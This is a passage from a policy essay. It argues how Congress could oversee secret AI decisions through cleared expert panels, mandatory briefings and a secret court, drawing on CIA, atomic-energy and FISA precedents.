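The CIA set similar limits on who was briefed about its interrogation programme. It briefed the leaders of the Senate committee in September 2002, after it had started using the harshest techniques. It briefed the other members in September 2006, on the day President George W. Bush told the public. Such briefings can help an administration, because it can later point out that leaders of both parties knew.

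Congress tightened the rule in 2010. The President must now give written reasons for a restricted briefing and send the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, he must brief them fully or explain again why he will not.

Even this weak protection would not cover most secret decisions about AI. Neither a company that ignores a safety warning nor an official who lets it do so is conducting a covert action. Clayton does have to keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, such as evidence that China had stolen a model's weights, but an incident report from OpenAI to Michael's committee probably falls outside that duty. The seven congressional leaders who heard about the atomic bomb in 1944 could at least have refused to fund it.

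### Who else could review a secret decision

Rockefeller had no expert to ask. Congress could appoint a standing panel of, say, a dozen AI researchers with clearances to read companies' reports to the Force and answer legislators' questions. The government has used outside scientists in this way since 1960, when it set up JASON, a group of mostly academic researchers who advise on classified technology. Panel members might leak secrets or take them to a competitor. That concern has some merit for model designs and training methods, but the panel would rarely need those. METR's six staff at Anthropic already work without access to the model's architecture. Panel members could read the other material on secure premises and accept a ban on working for AI companies for a year or two.

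A bigger weakness is that the executive branch grants clearances and can take them away. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. A panel working for Congress would need some protection against this, such as a rule requiring officials to give a committee their reasons before removing an expert.

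Congress could also give itself a right to the information. The obvious model is the 1946 law that required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep a joint committee "fully and currently informed." For AI, officials might brief the full intelligence committees, with cleared staff present, within days of serious incidents, new internal models and warnings that leaders had overridden. Some legislators might leak what they hear, but most of what they need to know would help an enemy very little. A list of who approved a model's use, for example, wouldn't help anyone build the model. Details of unfixed software flaws could be more useful to an enemy, so officials could report the number and severity of the flaws first and the details after a repair. The 180 days allowed for covert actions would be far too long, since a company can finish several new models in that time.

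A court could stop officials quickly, which neither experts nor committees could do. Since 1978 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has met in secret to approve surveillance of suspected spies. The executive branch could be required to get a similar panel's approval to keep an AI system, or a serious incident, secret from Congress for more than a month. Judges routinely handle classified evidence, so showing it to a few of them would add little risk. Delay need not be a serious problem either, because officials could act first in an emergency and apply to the court within seven days, as they already can with surveillance.

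The surveillance court, though, usually hears only the government's side and approves nearly every application. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court had approved all of those applications. In 2015 Congress had allowed the court to call on outside lawyers with security clearances, but mainly for novel legal questions. An AI panel would need someone to argue for disclosure in every case, with help from a technical expert. It would also need a way to learn of secrets that officials never brought to it, perhaps by letting company employees and civil servants write to the judges directly.
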